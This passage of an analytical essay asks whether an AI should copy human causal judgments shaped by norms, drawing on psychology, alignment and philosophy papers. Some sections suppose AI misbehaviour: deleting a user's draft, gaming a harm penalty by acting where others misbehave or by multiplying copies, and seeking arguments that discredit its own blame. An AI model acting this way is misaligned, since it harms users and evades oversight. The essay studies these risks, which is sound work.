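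Evans and colleagues judged their model against human inferences and hoped that later work would find other standards. In the pen case, that standard would be circular, because the question is whether the human judgments are right. People who think Smith really was the cause are also unlikely to describe their own judgment as biased.

Designers who tell a learner which bias people have can also name the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. An AI that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again. Similarly, a learner given blame as the only bias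 would have to attribute judgments about faulty wires to something other than bias, or assume that a person was to blame when nobody was.

More recent models cover other biases. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose odd choices come from imperfect memory, but it assumes that both the person and the learner know how the environment works. That assumption is harmless in the pen case, where the equation is clear. The designer would still have to decide whether to treat norms as part of the concept or part of the bias.

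### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could find the biases by itself. They simulated people with various biases moving around small grids to find rewards, and trained a neural network to imitate how each one planned. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner is given the person's goals on some tasks, or that the person plans nearly perfectly.

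Acting on the inferred values obtained, on average across the simulated people, about 90% of the maximum reward when the learner was given some of the rewards, and 86% when it started by assuming near-perfect planning. It obtained 67% when it assumed perfect planning throughout, and 80% when it assumed planning with random noise. But neural networks plan imprecisely. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm obtained 98%, compared with 87% for the network that was given some rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from imprecise planning outweighs the gain from learning the biases. Their full results are slightly more favorable to the network, because the exact algorithm did very badly with some of the people who acted partly at random, and averaged only 72%.

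When the simulated person planned perfectly, the version that made neither of the extra assumptions predicted 72% of the person's moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-perfect planning. But it learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. Acting on the values it inferred obtained less than 3% of the maximum reward, compared with 88% for the other version.

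The assumptions are harder to make about causal judgments. Norm effects reverse when either factor alone is enough to cause the outcome, so it isn't obvious which cases count as similar tasks. Assuming that people are nearly always right would favour the normative concept view from the start. Known rewards would correspond to cases where we already know the right causal verdict, but researchers disagree about the cases that matter.

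### Reducing the weight of suspect answers

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard formula for the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers and β represents how reliably people choose the better one. Developers usually use the same β for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it. A second language model estimates the probability D that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the new weight is

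β = logistic(k × (θ − D)).

Here θ sets how much suspicion is needed before a choice starts to lose weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls.

They tested this on a dataset covering 29 biases, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The trained model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 2% after training on the same labels with a fixed β. The improvement depended on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on all 21 biases that the judging model identified more than 85% of the time, but hardly rose on the four that it identified less than 55% of the time.

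The method is promising when we know the right answer. For example, people who read about Linda, a former student activist, tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues needed correct answers to choose k and θ, and a few labelled examples of each bias to calibrate the judge on the large dataset. For the pen case, the designer would first have to decide whether naming Smith alone is a bias, and tell the judge. If it is, answers that treat both people as causes get more weight and the system learns a descriptive concept of cause. If it isn't, the system learns a normative one.

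### Changing the situation instead of watching

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Observation to Intervention* that some biases cannot be detected from a person's choices alone. Suppose an option works half the time, and a user notices every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. She counts 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of outcomes as successes, so she chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the option worked 70% of the time. In simulations of this kind of bias, the classifiers they tried did no better than guessing.

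Intervening can help an observer tell a biased user from an unbiased one. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it because she explains the failures away. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types fairly reliably. But the test can't detect a user who overlooks some successes and sees every failure correctly, because she reacts to forced failures as an unbiased user with a less reliable option would. Biechy and colleagues did not test people, and they say real systems should never fabricate outcomes.

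*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in economic models, reward functions that fit past behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in a new environment. Experiments on people can therefore help to choose between them. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, whose learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Experiments help when a researcher has already narrowed the explanations to a few that predict different results.

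A learner could also wait for people to improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still learning to act well, and proves that a learner can infer their preferences in some settings but not in others. Waiting suits errors that fade with practice, but there is little sign that adults grow out of norm effects.

### Questions that would separate the explanations

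More ratings of the kind researchers already have would add little. It would be more useful to ask people several questions about the pen case and compare the answers:

- Would the receptionist have run out if Smith had not taken a pen?
- Did Smith cause the shortage?
- Is Smith responsible for it?
- What should the department change to prevent another one?

Researchers would ask the same about the assistant. They should give some participants only one of the questions, because a person who has just held Smith responsible may adjust her causal rating to match. The main explanations then make the following predictions:

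| Explanation | Dependence on each act | Causal ratings follow |
|---|---|---|
| Blame distorts beliefs about what happened | Higher for Smith | Blame |
| People hear the question as one about accountability | Equal | Responsibility |
| "Cause" means roughly "responsible" | Equal | Responsibility |
| "Cause" picks out what is worth changing | Equal | What should change |
| People name whichever cause is useful to mention | Equal | Often what should change |

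The question about dependence would show whether people are wrong about the facts, which causal ratings alone can't show. Comparing answers about responsibility with answers about what should change would help distinguish the responsibility view from the argument from purpose, especially in cases where the two differ. When one person is enough to set off the motion detector, for instance, people might hold Billy more responsible for breaking the rule but still rate him as less of a cause, which would mean that "cause" can't simply mean "responsible".

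Some explanations would still fit the answers equally well, because they disagree about whether norms affect the meaning of "cause" or only how people interpret or answer the question. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. He reasons that their preferences stay the same while the biases may differ. The same reasoning supports asking several questions, but if blame affected all the answers equally, they would agree and still be biased.

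The same people should also judge matched cases side by side, as Güver and Kneer's participants did. Each pair could differ in only one respect, such as whether the rule allows Smith to take a pen, how often professors take pens, or whether one missing pen is enough to cause the shortage. Researchers should vary the order of the cases. They should also include some pairs that differ only in a detail nobody thinks relevant, such as the colour of the pens, to find out how often people change a rating just because the cases differ. If a person rates both cases the same, she probably doesn't think the difference matters, whatever effect it has on people who see only one case. If her ratings differ, she may be using a normative concept, answering a question about accountability, or showing a bias that persists even when she compares the cases.

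Finally, researchers could show a participant how her ratings differed between the two cases. They would explain that the shortage depended equally on Smith's act in both and that only the rule was different, and ask whether she wants to keep her ratings. They could then ask what she would want the office program to do before it takes one of the last two pens. This last question matters most to a designer, because the competing explanations imply different actions.

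This would remove confusion about the facts and some careless answers, but it could also create new opinions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which some participants changed their minds after Slovic and Tversky argued that one answer to a decision problem was the rational one. So researchers should give half the participants an argument for ignoring the rule and the other half an argument for taking it into account, then ask them again some weeks later. If people mostly agree with whichever argument they heard, their final verdicts are weak evidence of what they valued beforehand.

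A verdict that survives all this could still be a stubborn bias, because considered answers are also behaviour, so the impossibility result applies to them too. The designer would need to add an assumption, for example that people's verdicts reflect what they care about if they keep them after seeing exactly how the cases differ. That may not be the right standard, but it would let the learner use the answers to label norm effects as values or errors. If people kept the ratings that Güver and Kneer's participants gave when they saw the festival stories side by side, most would label the green-cap effect an error. They would disagree about the smoking ban, though, and the learner would still have to decide how to handle that disagreement.

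## What could go right and wrong if an AI copies human causal judgment?

A designer who can't tell which norm effects reflect values and which are errors might let the AI copy them all. The office program would then learn to call Professor Smith the cause of the pen shortage, and would apply the same concept of cause when deciding whether its own acts cause harm.

Such a program would at least be easy to predict and argue with. Anyone who knew the department's rule could guess the program's verdict. If Smith objected that the rule had changed last week, or that the receptionist had given him permission, the program would treat this as a reason to revise its judgment about whether he caused the shortage, whereas a fully corrected program would revise only its judgment about whether he was at fault.

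Its explanations would also use the word "cause" as people expect. Gill and colleagues cite experiments by Kirfel and others in which people inferred norms from causal statements. If the program told a new employee that the assistant caused the shortage, she would probably conclude that assistants aren't supposed to take pens. A corrected program could say the same thing and be right by its own definition, but it would mislead her. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so a program that shared people's intuitions might also be better at predicting whom a court would hold liable.

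### Responsibility for what one could have prevented

Copying would also stop the program from counting itself as a cause of everything it could have prevented. It could have prevented the shortage by ordering more pens, locking the cupboard or warning the receptionist. If all such omissions count as causes, an instruction to avoid causing harm gives the program a reason to interfere in every minor mishap in the building. People are more selective and tend to count an omission as a cause when the person was supposed to act, like the neighbour who promised to water the flowers.

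An AI can avoid some of this excess responsibility without using norms. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, trained an agent not to be the actual cause of harm in a simple dilemma. Albert is camping in a dry forest that a pyromaniac will burn down whatever Albert does. A safe campsite is worth 10 points. An unsafe one is easier to reach and worth 20, but camping there also sets the forest on fire. The fire subtracts 100 points, so an agent that maximises its total camps unsafely and gets −80 instead of −90.

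Herlau's method charges the agent for the fire only to the extent that it is to blame for one of the fire's actual causes. Roughly, its blame for a cause is

1 − (expected time until the cause occurs, given what the agent does) / (longest time the agent could have expected to delay it).

The trained agent camped safely and averaged about −90 points. Its estimated blame was 0.989 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act, which the agent had no way to delay. The forest burned down anyway, so the agent gave up 10 points only to avoid being a cause of the fire. Herlau doesn't claim this captures all of morality. The designer also has to supply the causal model.

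The method uses a version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause, which doesn't include norms. But under this definition, the agent would be to blame for the pyromaniac's fire if it could have hidden his matches and chose not to. People would probably want to know whether stopping him was the agent's job, and a program that copied their judgments would take that into account.

Even copying human causal judgment might leave an observant AI responsible for a lot. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the factory case in which Janet forgets to oil a machine. Kate, who works in human resources, notices but doesn't oil it either, and the machine breaks down. Oiling it wasn't Kate's job, yet according to the answer, which is taken from human judgments, she was a cause. The accompanying explanation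 mentions that her omission was intentional. An AI that monitors a whole building would often be in Kate's position.

### A penalty that depends on other people's conduct

Suppose a designer penalises the program for contributing to harm, and bases the size of the penalty on how much of a cause people would consider it. Icard and colleagues proposed the necessity-sufficiency measure to explain people's ratings, but a penalty learned from those ratings might behave similarly, so we can use the measure to estimate roughly what could happen. The calculations below use made-up probabilities for illustration.

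Suppose the harm requires both the program's act and someone else's, and that, as before, a permitted act has probability 0.9 and a forbidden one 0.1. If the program's own act is permitted, it scores 0.91 when the other person follows the rules but only 0.19 when that person breaks one, although its act is the same and the harm depends on it equally in both cases. If taking a pen is worth 0.5 to the program on the same scale as the penalty, it will leave the pen when Smith is allowed to take one and take it when he isn't, so it would gain from acting where other people misbehave. It would also have a reason to recommend banning professors from taking pens, even if it expected them to ignore the ban, because the ban alone would reduce its penalty.

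In a program trained on real ratings, the incentive would have the same direction but would probably be weaker. In Gill and colleagues' library experiment, one person's wrongdoing lowered a well-behaved person's rating by less than a point.

The measure also gives a harmful act a lower score as it becomes more common. If the harm requires both the program's act and another person's, and the other person's has a probability of 0.5, raising the probability of the program's act from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers its score from 0.95 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) to 0.55 (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). If these probabilities match how often the program acts, and the same share of its acts leads to harm in each case, nine times as many harmful acts would bring only about five times the total penalty. This could matter for an AI that runs as many copies, since the copies could make an act normal by all doing it. A clear rule against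 the act might limit the problem, because people still tended to name the professor as the cause in the study where professors always took pens despite the ban.

When either act alone is enough to cause the harm, deflation creates a different problem, because the AI would receive a smaller penalty for doing harm in a forbidden way than in a permitted one.

These patterns may do less damage among people, who usually judge causes after the fact and seldom plan their behaviour around the ratings they will get. But a program trained to minimise a penalty would learn to exploit the patterns.

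### Rules that should not exist

An AI that copies human causal judgment can also treat someone as the cause of a problem because she broke an unjust rule. Suppose the department lets everyone take pens except staff born abroad, and a foreign-born employee and a local colleague take the last two pens. With the same illustrative probabilities, she scores 0.99 and he scores 0.19. A program that used these scores to decide who had harmed the receptionist would hold her responsible for the shortage mainly because the department discriminates against her.

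A defender of the normative concept view could reply that an unjust rule shouldn't affect the judgment. But then someone has to decide which rules are unjust before the program can judge causes. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that we can identify the relevant norms first, which is easier when the only rule is about stationery than when a rule may be unjust.

People seem to use their own moral views when they judge causation, as the pro-life and pro-choice participants did when they disagreed. So people who reject the department's rule might not single out the foreign-born employee as the cause, but a program would learn from whoever supplied its ratings. A rule may affect even people who see no point in it, as Güver and Kneer found with silly norms, though they did not test unjust ones.

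The effect on listeners could make this worse. If people infer norms from causal statements, a new employee who hears that her foreign-born colleague caused the shortage may conclude that the colleague did something wrong. If the program said instead that both people took pens and that one of them broke a rule against foreign-born staff taking them, she could object to the rule. That is hard to do if the explanation leaves the rule out and she doesn't already know it.

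### When the AI is one link in the chain

An AI that copied people's causal judgments would also copy the way they judge AI systems. Carro and Lagnado studied these judgments in five online experiments with UK and US participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to generate money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal contribution at 80.4 and the user's at 42.2. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned broken norms, 26% intention or foreseeability, and 20% autonomy. An AI that copied these ratings would therefore copy more than the influence of norms.

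The third experiment swapped the roles of the human and the AI. The table compares its average causal ratings with those from the second experiment, which used the original roles.

| Role in the story | Human in this role | AI in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the other to hack bank accounts | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Hacks the accounts as instructed | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Tells the other to generate money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
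| Decides to hack the accounts and does so | 92.7 | 79.5 |

Participants rated the AI as less of a cause than a human in every role. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party. For the party that hacked as instructed, the average estimate was 21.8 when it was the AI and 23.3 when it was the human. Participants apparently thought the loss depended about as much on the AI hacker as on the human one, but still rated the human 22 points higher as a cause.

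An AI that copied these ratings would treat its own harmful acts as less causal than the same acts by a person. It would also see itself as less of a cause of a hack that a user had specified, since the AI's rating fell from 79.5 to 62.2 in that case. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as having little autonomy. That may be a sensible view of a tool that can't refuse an order. But if the AI can refuse, copying the ratings would give it an excuse based on a false belief about what it can do.

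The fourth experiment added a developer who either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer at about 82 for skipping the tests and about 78 for ignoring the results. Adding the developer lowered the user's rating but left the AI's largely unchanged. Carro and Lagnado suggest that a new human in the chain affects only how people judge other humans. The necessity-sufficiency measure may also explain this, because it predicts that another party's violation makes less difference to the rating of someone who has also broken a norm. The AI had broken a norm, and the rating of the user who ordered the hack fell less clearly than that of the user who only asked for money and had broken no norm.

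How a story describes an AI can also change the ratings. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating dropped from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user had done the same thing. A company could therefore influence a program that copied these judgments by describing its product as several components. All five experiments used versions of one fictional crime, so the effects may differ in size in other cases.

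### How closely language models match people

Language models learn from human writing, so they might copy norm effects without anyone intending it. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early test, used 144 causal stories and 62 moral ones from psychology and philosophy papers. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story, and the researchers classed the result as yes, no or ambiguous. GPT-4 agreed with people on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones, the highest figures among the models compared. Always answering "no" would have matched about 35% of the causal stories. The models also weighted factors such as norm violations differently from people. Nie and colleagues reported "agreement" instead of "accuracy" to avoid implying that more agreement is always better.

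Zhang and colleagues' later benchmark treats the human answer as correct. They started with 133 stories from an existing collection, wrote 30 variants that asked about a different event, and had GPT-4o rewrite most of these in new settings, for a total of 1,093 stories. They also built a system in which a language model identifies features of the story, such as whether someone broke a norm, and a fixed algorithm turns these into a verdict. They report that this system consistently brings models closer to human judgments. However, they used the same algorithm to check the answers to the rewritten stories, so a system that identifies the features correctly will do well on them. The rewritten stories also kept the original answers, with no new human judgments collected for them.

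Two other studies of newer models tested causal reasoning, but not norm effects. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, asked people and four models how likely an event was, given information about its causes and effects. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the answers that probability theory requires, while other models were more like people or failed to show some expected patterns. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that asking models to reason step by step made the less human-like ones answer more like people, with rank correlations of up to about 0.85. These results suggest that a model's agreement with people can depend on its training and on how it is prompted.

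A model can match people's judgments of responsibility but differ on what should follow from them. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a history of behaviour such as heavy drinking. On a five-point scale, 12 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, compared with 4.42 for people. But most people gave the kidney to the less culpable patient, while the models mostly allocated it at random, with responses that described deciding by behaviour as unfair. For most model families, extended reasoning raised the responsibility ratings but did not make the allocations more like people's.

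The models' way of allocating kidneys may well be better than people's. But a designer who had checked only the responsibility ratings would not have known how the models would allocate them. Similarly, a program could match people's ratings of Smith and still give a different answer about who should apologise.

### Matching verdicts without the right reasons

Even a program that matched people on both questions might do so for the wrong reasons. Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish *moral performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is giving them based on morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes their *facsimile problem*, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

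The pen story illustrates the problem because it appears in so many papers that a model may have just learned the usual answer. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, the paper calls for questions that models have not seen. It also calls for varying each question's wording and format, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

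Familiar stories can also make the task too easy by making it obvious what matters. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Kilov and colleagues, tested whether models could identify the morally relevant features of a situation. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard stories, but several did significantly worse than people when new stories mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Newer models may do better, but the comparison shows that standard stories can hide a model's trouble picking out what matters.

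May says that tests should include both changes that matter morally and changes that don't. For example, a surprise party can justify deceiving one's spouse, but the fact that it is Tuesday can't. In the festival story, a test could change whether Mark is wearing the green cap and check that the program's verdict stays the same. A program that copied people's ratings perfectly would fail this test, because people who saw only one version rated Mark as more of a cause when he had left the cap off.

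The same test is harder to design for the pen case. A tester can change whether the rule allows Smith to take a pen, but must first decide whether that should change the program's causal verdict. The normative concept view implies that it should, while the bias view implies that the program should consider the rule only when deciding who is at fault, not when judging causation.

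## By what standard could an AI correct human causal judgment, and what might be lost?

To keep silly and unjust rules from affecting the office program's causal judgments, a designer has to decide which of people's judgments are errors. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, warns that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. Ratings alone can't tell the two apart, so the designer needs a separate standard of error. A judgment might count as an error if it fails to serve its purpose, if the people concerned would give it up on reflection, if its source has nothing to do with its truth, or if it treats equivalent cases differently.

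Three versions of the festival story, in which Mark's cigarette ignites Lauren's coloured powder, help to compare these standards. In the first, the festival forbids smoking. In the second, it allows smoking, but Mark isn't wearing the green cap. In the third, which Güver and Kneer did not test, Mark breaks no rule, but hardly anyone at the festival smokes. People would probably rate Mark as more of a cause in all three than at a festival where smoking is allowed and common, even though the explosion depends on his cigarette in the same way in every case. The effect of rarity is the least certain of the three.

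### Does the judgment serve its purpose?

Suppose that, as Hitchcock and Knobe argue, singling out a cause helps people find something worth changing. The smoking ban's effect on the ratings is then useful, because enforcing the ban would prevent another explosion, but the cap rule's effect is an error, because enforcing that rule would prevent nothing. The effect of rarity is useful if powder is more common at festivals than smokers are, because removing a cigarette will then usually prevent an explosion.

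But Lauren could also switch to a powder that doesn't burn. That would prevent such explosions no matter who smokes, and is probably easier than watching a crowd for cigarettes. A designer who cared only about prevention might therefore have to correct people's ratings even where nobody broke a rule or did anything unusual. Woodward's example of the malnourished patient raised the same possibility.

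That would be a large revision, and people could reasonably ask why they should accept it. Queloz's *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* (2022) argues that a revised concept has a claim on people only if it serves concerns they already have. It borrows Wittgenstein's analogy of giving someone a razor blade when they asked for a bread knife, because the razor blade is sharper. After the explosion, the organisers want to prevent another one, while the injured may want to know who wronged them. A concept of cause designed purely for prevention would serve the organisers better and the injured worse.

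The word "cause" may have too many uses for this standard to give one answer. Van de Poel, in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, argues that generic concepts are hard to redesign because they have no clearly defined function. Cause seems to be a generic concept, and Sawyer, in *Kinds of Kinds*, groups causation with truth and knowledge. The standard works better where someone has already set the purpose, as with an accident report.

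### Would people keep the judgment after reflection?

Philosophers have often defined what a person should value as what an ideal adviser, a better-informed and clearer-thinking version of her, would value. A related method, *reflective equilibrium*, has people adjust their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider background theories, such as what psychologists know about blame. On either approach, a causal judgment is an error if the person would give it up when better informed and thinking more clearly, or after making these adjustments.

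Most of Güver and Kneer's participants gave up the cap effect when they compared cases side by side, but they were split over the smoking ban. The experiments don't show how people would treat rarity in such a comparison.

The result may also depend on where reflection starts. Someone who first considers the neighbour who promised to water the flowers may conclude that norms matter to causation, and so keep their verdict about the ban. Someone who first considers a poisoning may decide that causation concerns only what happened, and give up that verdict. Both could end with principles that fit their judgments. What people are told may also sway them. Even an ideal adviser who knew everything relevant would have to decide how much each fact matters.

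These are instances of a general difficulty. *On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity and indeterminacy among the problems with letting an idealised self determine what one should value. It concludes that the view is ill-suited to providing an authoritative standard unless one makes strong empirical assumptions. For causal judgment, the verdict is indeterminate if reflection from different starting points leads to different answers. Choosing the right starting point would be circular, because it would require the kind of standard that reflection was supposed to supply.

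The result of reflection may also depend on who is reflecting. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, sometimes under oppression. A foreign-born employee who has lived for years with a rule against taking pens might sincerely agree that she caused the shortage. Giving her more information might not help, because she may already know all the facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore consider aligning AI with informed preferences only a partial solution.

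A program could try to do the reflecting itself. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares training in which models criticise and revise answers with the search for equilibrium, and adversarial testing with looking for places where the equilibrium breaks down. But a model can reach coherent verdicts that nobody injured in the explosion has considered, so this would not amount to agreement by the people concerned. The program may also influence their own reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes research on how people and AI systems shape each other over time. If a program has explained accidents to people for years, their considered judgments may partly repeat its explanations.

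### Does the judgment's source discredit it?

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain debunking with an example. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments have the same form. Their premises are that natural selection shaped people's values and that it does not track moral truth, and their conclusion is that those values are unjustified.

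Dale and Saad discuss values, not causal judgments, but Rose's argument about blame works similarly. A narrower version of it, applied to Mark, runs:

1. A wish to blame Mark raised people's ratings of him as a cause.
2. A wish to blame does not track what caused the explosion.
3. So the increase in the ratings is unjustified.

If blame explains the cap effect, the argument works well in that case, because on nearly any view a missing cap is irrelevant to what caused the explosion. In the smoking ban case, the second premise assumes that rules are irrelevant to causation, which is the point in dispute between the bias view and the normative concept view. Dale and Saad note that debunking arguments against etiquette cannot succeed, because people's attitudes settle what good etiquette is. If norms also help settle what counts as a cause, the ban's influence on the ratings is no more suspicious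 than the influence of people's attitudes on judgments about etiquette. Rarity raises the same question, though its effect probably comes from the ease with which people imagine the usual thing happening, rather than from blame.

But a defender of the normative concept view can't altogether ignore where a causal judgment comes from. Dale and Saad consider *constructivism*, the view that the moral facts are whatever a certain kind of reflection on people's moral attitudes would settle on. Even on this view, evidence about a belief's origins can count against the belief if such reflection would drop it once those origins were known. Similarly, if people would withdraw their verdict about the ban once they learned that the verdict came from anger at Mark, its source matters even if people's attitudes help determine what a cause is.

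Even a successful debunking argument gives only a reason to distrust a rating and doesn't supply the right one. The larger worry is that debunking can undermine too much. Evolution and upbringing presumably shaped people's whole ability to pick out causes, and they may have favoured useful judgments over true ones. If that discredited the judgments, it would discredit even the plain observation that the explosion depended on a cigarette. Dale and Saad consider such global arguments the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up the large share of our beliefs it threatens.

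Narrower arguments can also be applied too widely. Dale and Saad describe an AI that learns to discount prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts, and then discards warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. A program that learned to discount causal judgments made in anger might likewise dismiss an assault victim's accurate account of who hurt her.

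Dale and Saad doubt that designers can avoid the problem by hiding debunking arguments from a capable AI, since it will probably find or reconstruct them. An AI that first encountered these arguments after deployment could change its values. But an AI trained to respond to them might question its own training because it knows that fallible people shaped its values, or it might seek out arguments that would leave it with values that are easier to satisfy. A program penalised for causing harm would have a reason to look for arguments that discredit judgments that it caused the harm.

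They conclude that it is better for an AI to revise its values too little than too much, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct response would not make a dangerous AI safe.

### Does the judgment treat equivalent cases alike?

Consistency seems to require less theory, but someone has to decide which cases are equivalent. If cases with the same causal equation are equivalent, all three effects are errors. If relevant rules can also distinguish cases, the effect of the smoking ban is legitimate. An inconsistency also doesn't show which judgment to change. If someone gives Mark a rating of 6 with the ban and 4 without it, she could make her ratings consistent by choosing 4, 5 or 6 for both.

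Queloz adds that consistency and precision don't by themselves give people a reason to adopt a concept. Some philosophers have tried to replace the vague everyday idea of a person with a precise one. If the precise idea permitted infanticide in situations where the everyday idea makes it abhorrent, one might well think the added precision wasn't worth it. Queloz also discusses Bernard Williams's reply to Ronald Dworkin, who defined liberty so that it could not conflict with equality. Williams objected that people would still want things that conflict, and the new definition would only hide this. A perfectly consistent concept of cause might similarly hide a conflict between preventing accidents and holding people to account.

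The four standards give the following results:

| Standard | Smoking ban | Green-cap rule | Rare smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, if it is prevention | Keep the effect | Correct it | Keep it if powder is more common than smokers |
| Agreement after reflection | People disagree | Correct it | Unknown |
| Debunking | Correct it if "cause" is descriptive | Correct it | Correct it if "cause" is descriptive |
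| Consistency | Correct it unless the ban is a relevant difference | Correct it | Correct it unless rarity is a relevant difference |

All four standards count the cap effect as an error. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the main evidence about reflection comes from side-by-side comparisons, which also test consistency. But even without ratings, we can see that wearing caps would not prevent explosions. In the other two cases, the designer must first choose a purpose, a way of reflecting or a view of what "cause" means, and reasonable people will choose differently.

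### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a way to avoid making that choice once for every system. They argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects, and that preferences are only evidence about what those standards should be. They note that people who rate a language model's answers are usually judging whether the answers are helpful or harmless, not reporting what they want. Ratings of Mark could likewise be used as evidence when people negotiate a standard, without settling what it should be.

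A program that investigates accidents might then list everything the explosion depended on, because it is meant to recommend changes. One that assesses insurance claims might consider the smoking ban but not the caps. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also argues that different kinds of AI system may need different principles. It adds that we can seldom work out what people would agree to under ideal conditions, so systems need workable approximations.

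For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't assume certainty about what someone wants, helps that person make informed choices and respects other people's interests. The office staff could apply this ideal without agreeing on what a cause is. For instance, they could require the program to warn the receptionist before it takes one of the last two pens. Such rules can't cover every situation, but they reduce how often the program has to interpret the word "cause".

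When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the norms that those people would hypothetically agree on, or letting them use separate systems if this places little burden on anyone else. They acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when a system places a large burden on others, and judgments about who caused an injury often place such a burden on someone. Existing roles can also be unjust. For example, the department might have negotiated its rule against foreign-born staff without consulting them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would exclude such a rule because they want standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject, but the designer then has to decide what is reasonable.

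### What correction could cost

Correction can remove a distinction that people would defend. Suppose a thief robs a woman who is walking home through a park. The robbery would not have happened without the thief, or without her decision to walk there, so a fully corrected program would count both as causes. People infer from causal statements that someone broke a norm, so anyone who heard this answer would probably think the program was blaming her. The program could add that only the thief did wrong, but many people would still reject the claim that her decision was a cause.

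Philosophers have debated a similar problem about replacing everyday concepts, a practice now called *conceptual engineering*. Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague concepts with precise ones that are fruitful, simple, and similar enough to the originals to do the same theoretical work (Pinder 2018, *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*). Physicists, for example, use temperature instead of the everyday idea of one thing being warmer than another. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that using a scientific concept to solve a philosophical problem about an everyday one would only "change the subject". He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

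The receptionist could make the same complaint if she asked who caused the shortage and the program listed everything the shortage depended on. Pinder thinks Strawson's objection is subtler than the slogan. Everyday concepts have uses that scientific ones don't, such as pleading in court and judging people's conduct, and the puzzles arise from those uses. Strawson also thought that solving a puzzle requires explaining why things seemed otherwise. A program that calls the assistant a cause should therefore at least explain why the receptionist was inclined to name only Smith.

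Philosophers still disagree about how serious the objection is. In *Changing the Subject*, Sundell (2020) argues that a reply by Herman Cappelen succeeds against one version of it, while *The Old Problem Problem* argues that nobody has yet answered it fully.

Philosophers disagree about what should replace ordinary causal judgments, so a corrected program would also spread its designers' theory of causation. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that liberal democracies have reason to keep it difficult for anyone to change people's concepts. Whoever had that power could abuse it, and could also engineer consent by changing the concepts people use to decide whether power is legitimate. If a widely used AI changed what people meant by "causing harm", they would be judging the AI's conduct by its developer's standard. Queloz and Bieber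 make exceptions for professions such as medicine, where everyone needs to mean the same thing by the name of a disease. They also treat these dangers as reasons to weigh against others, not as grounds for an absolute ban.

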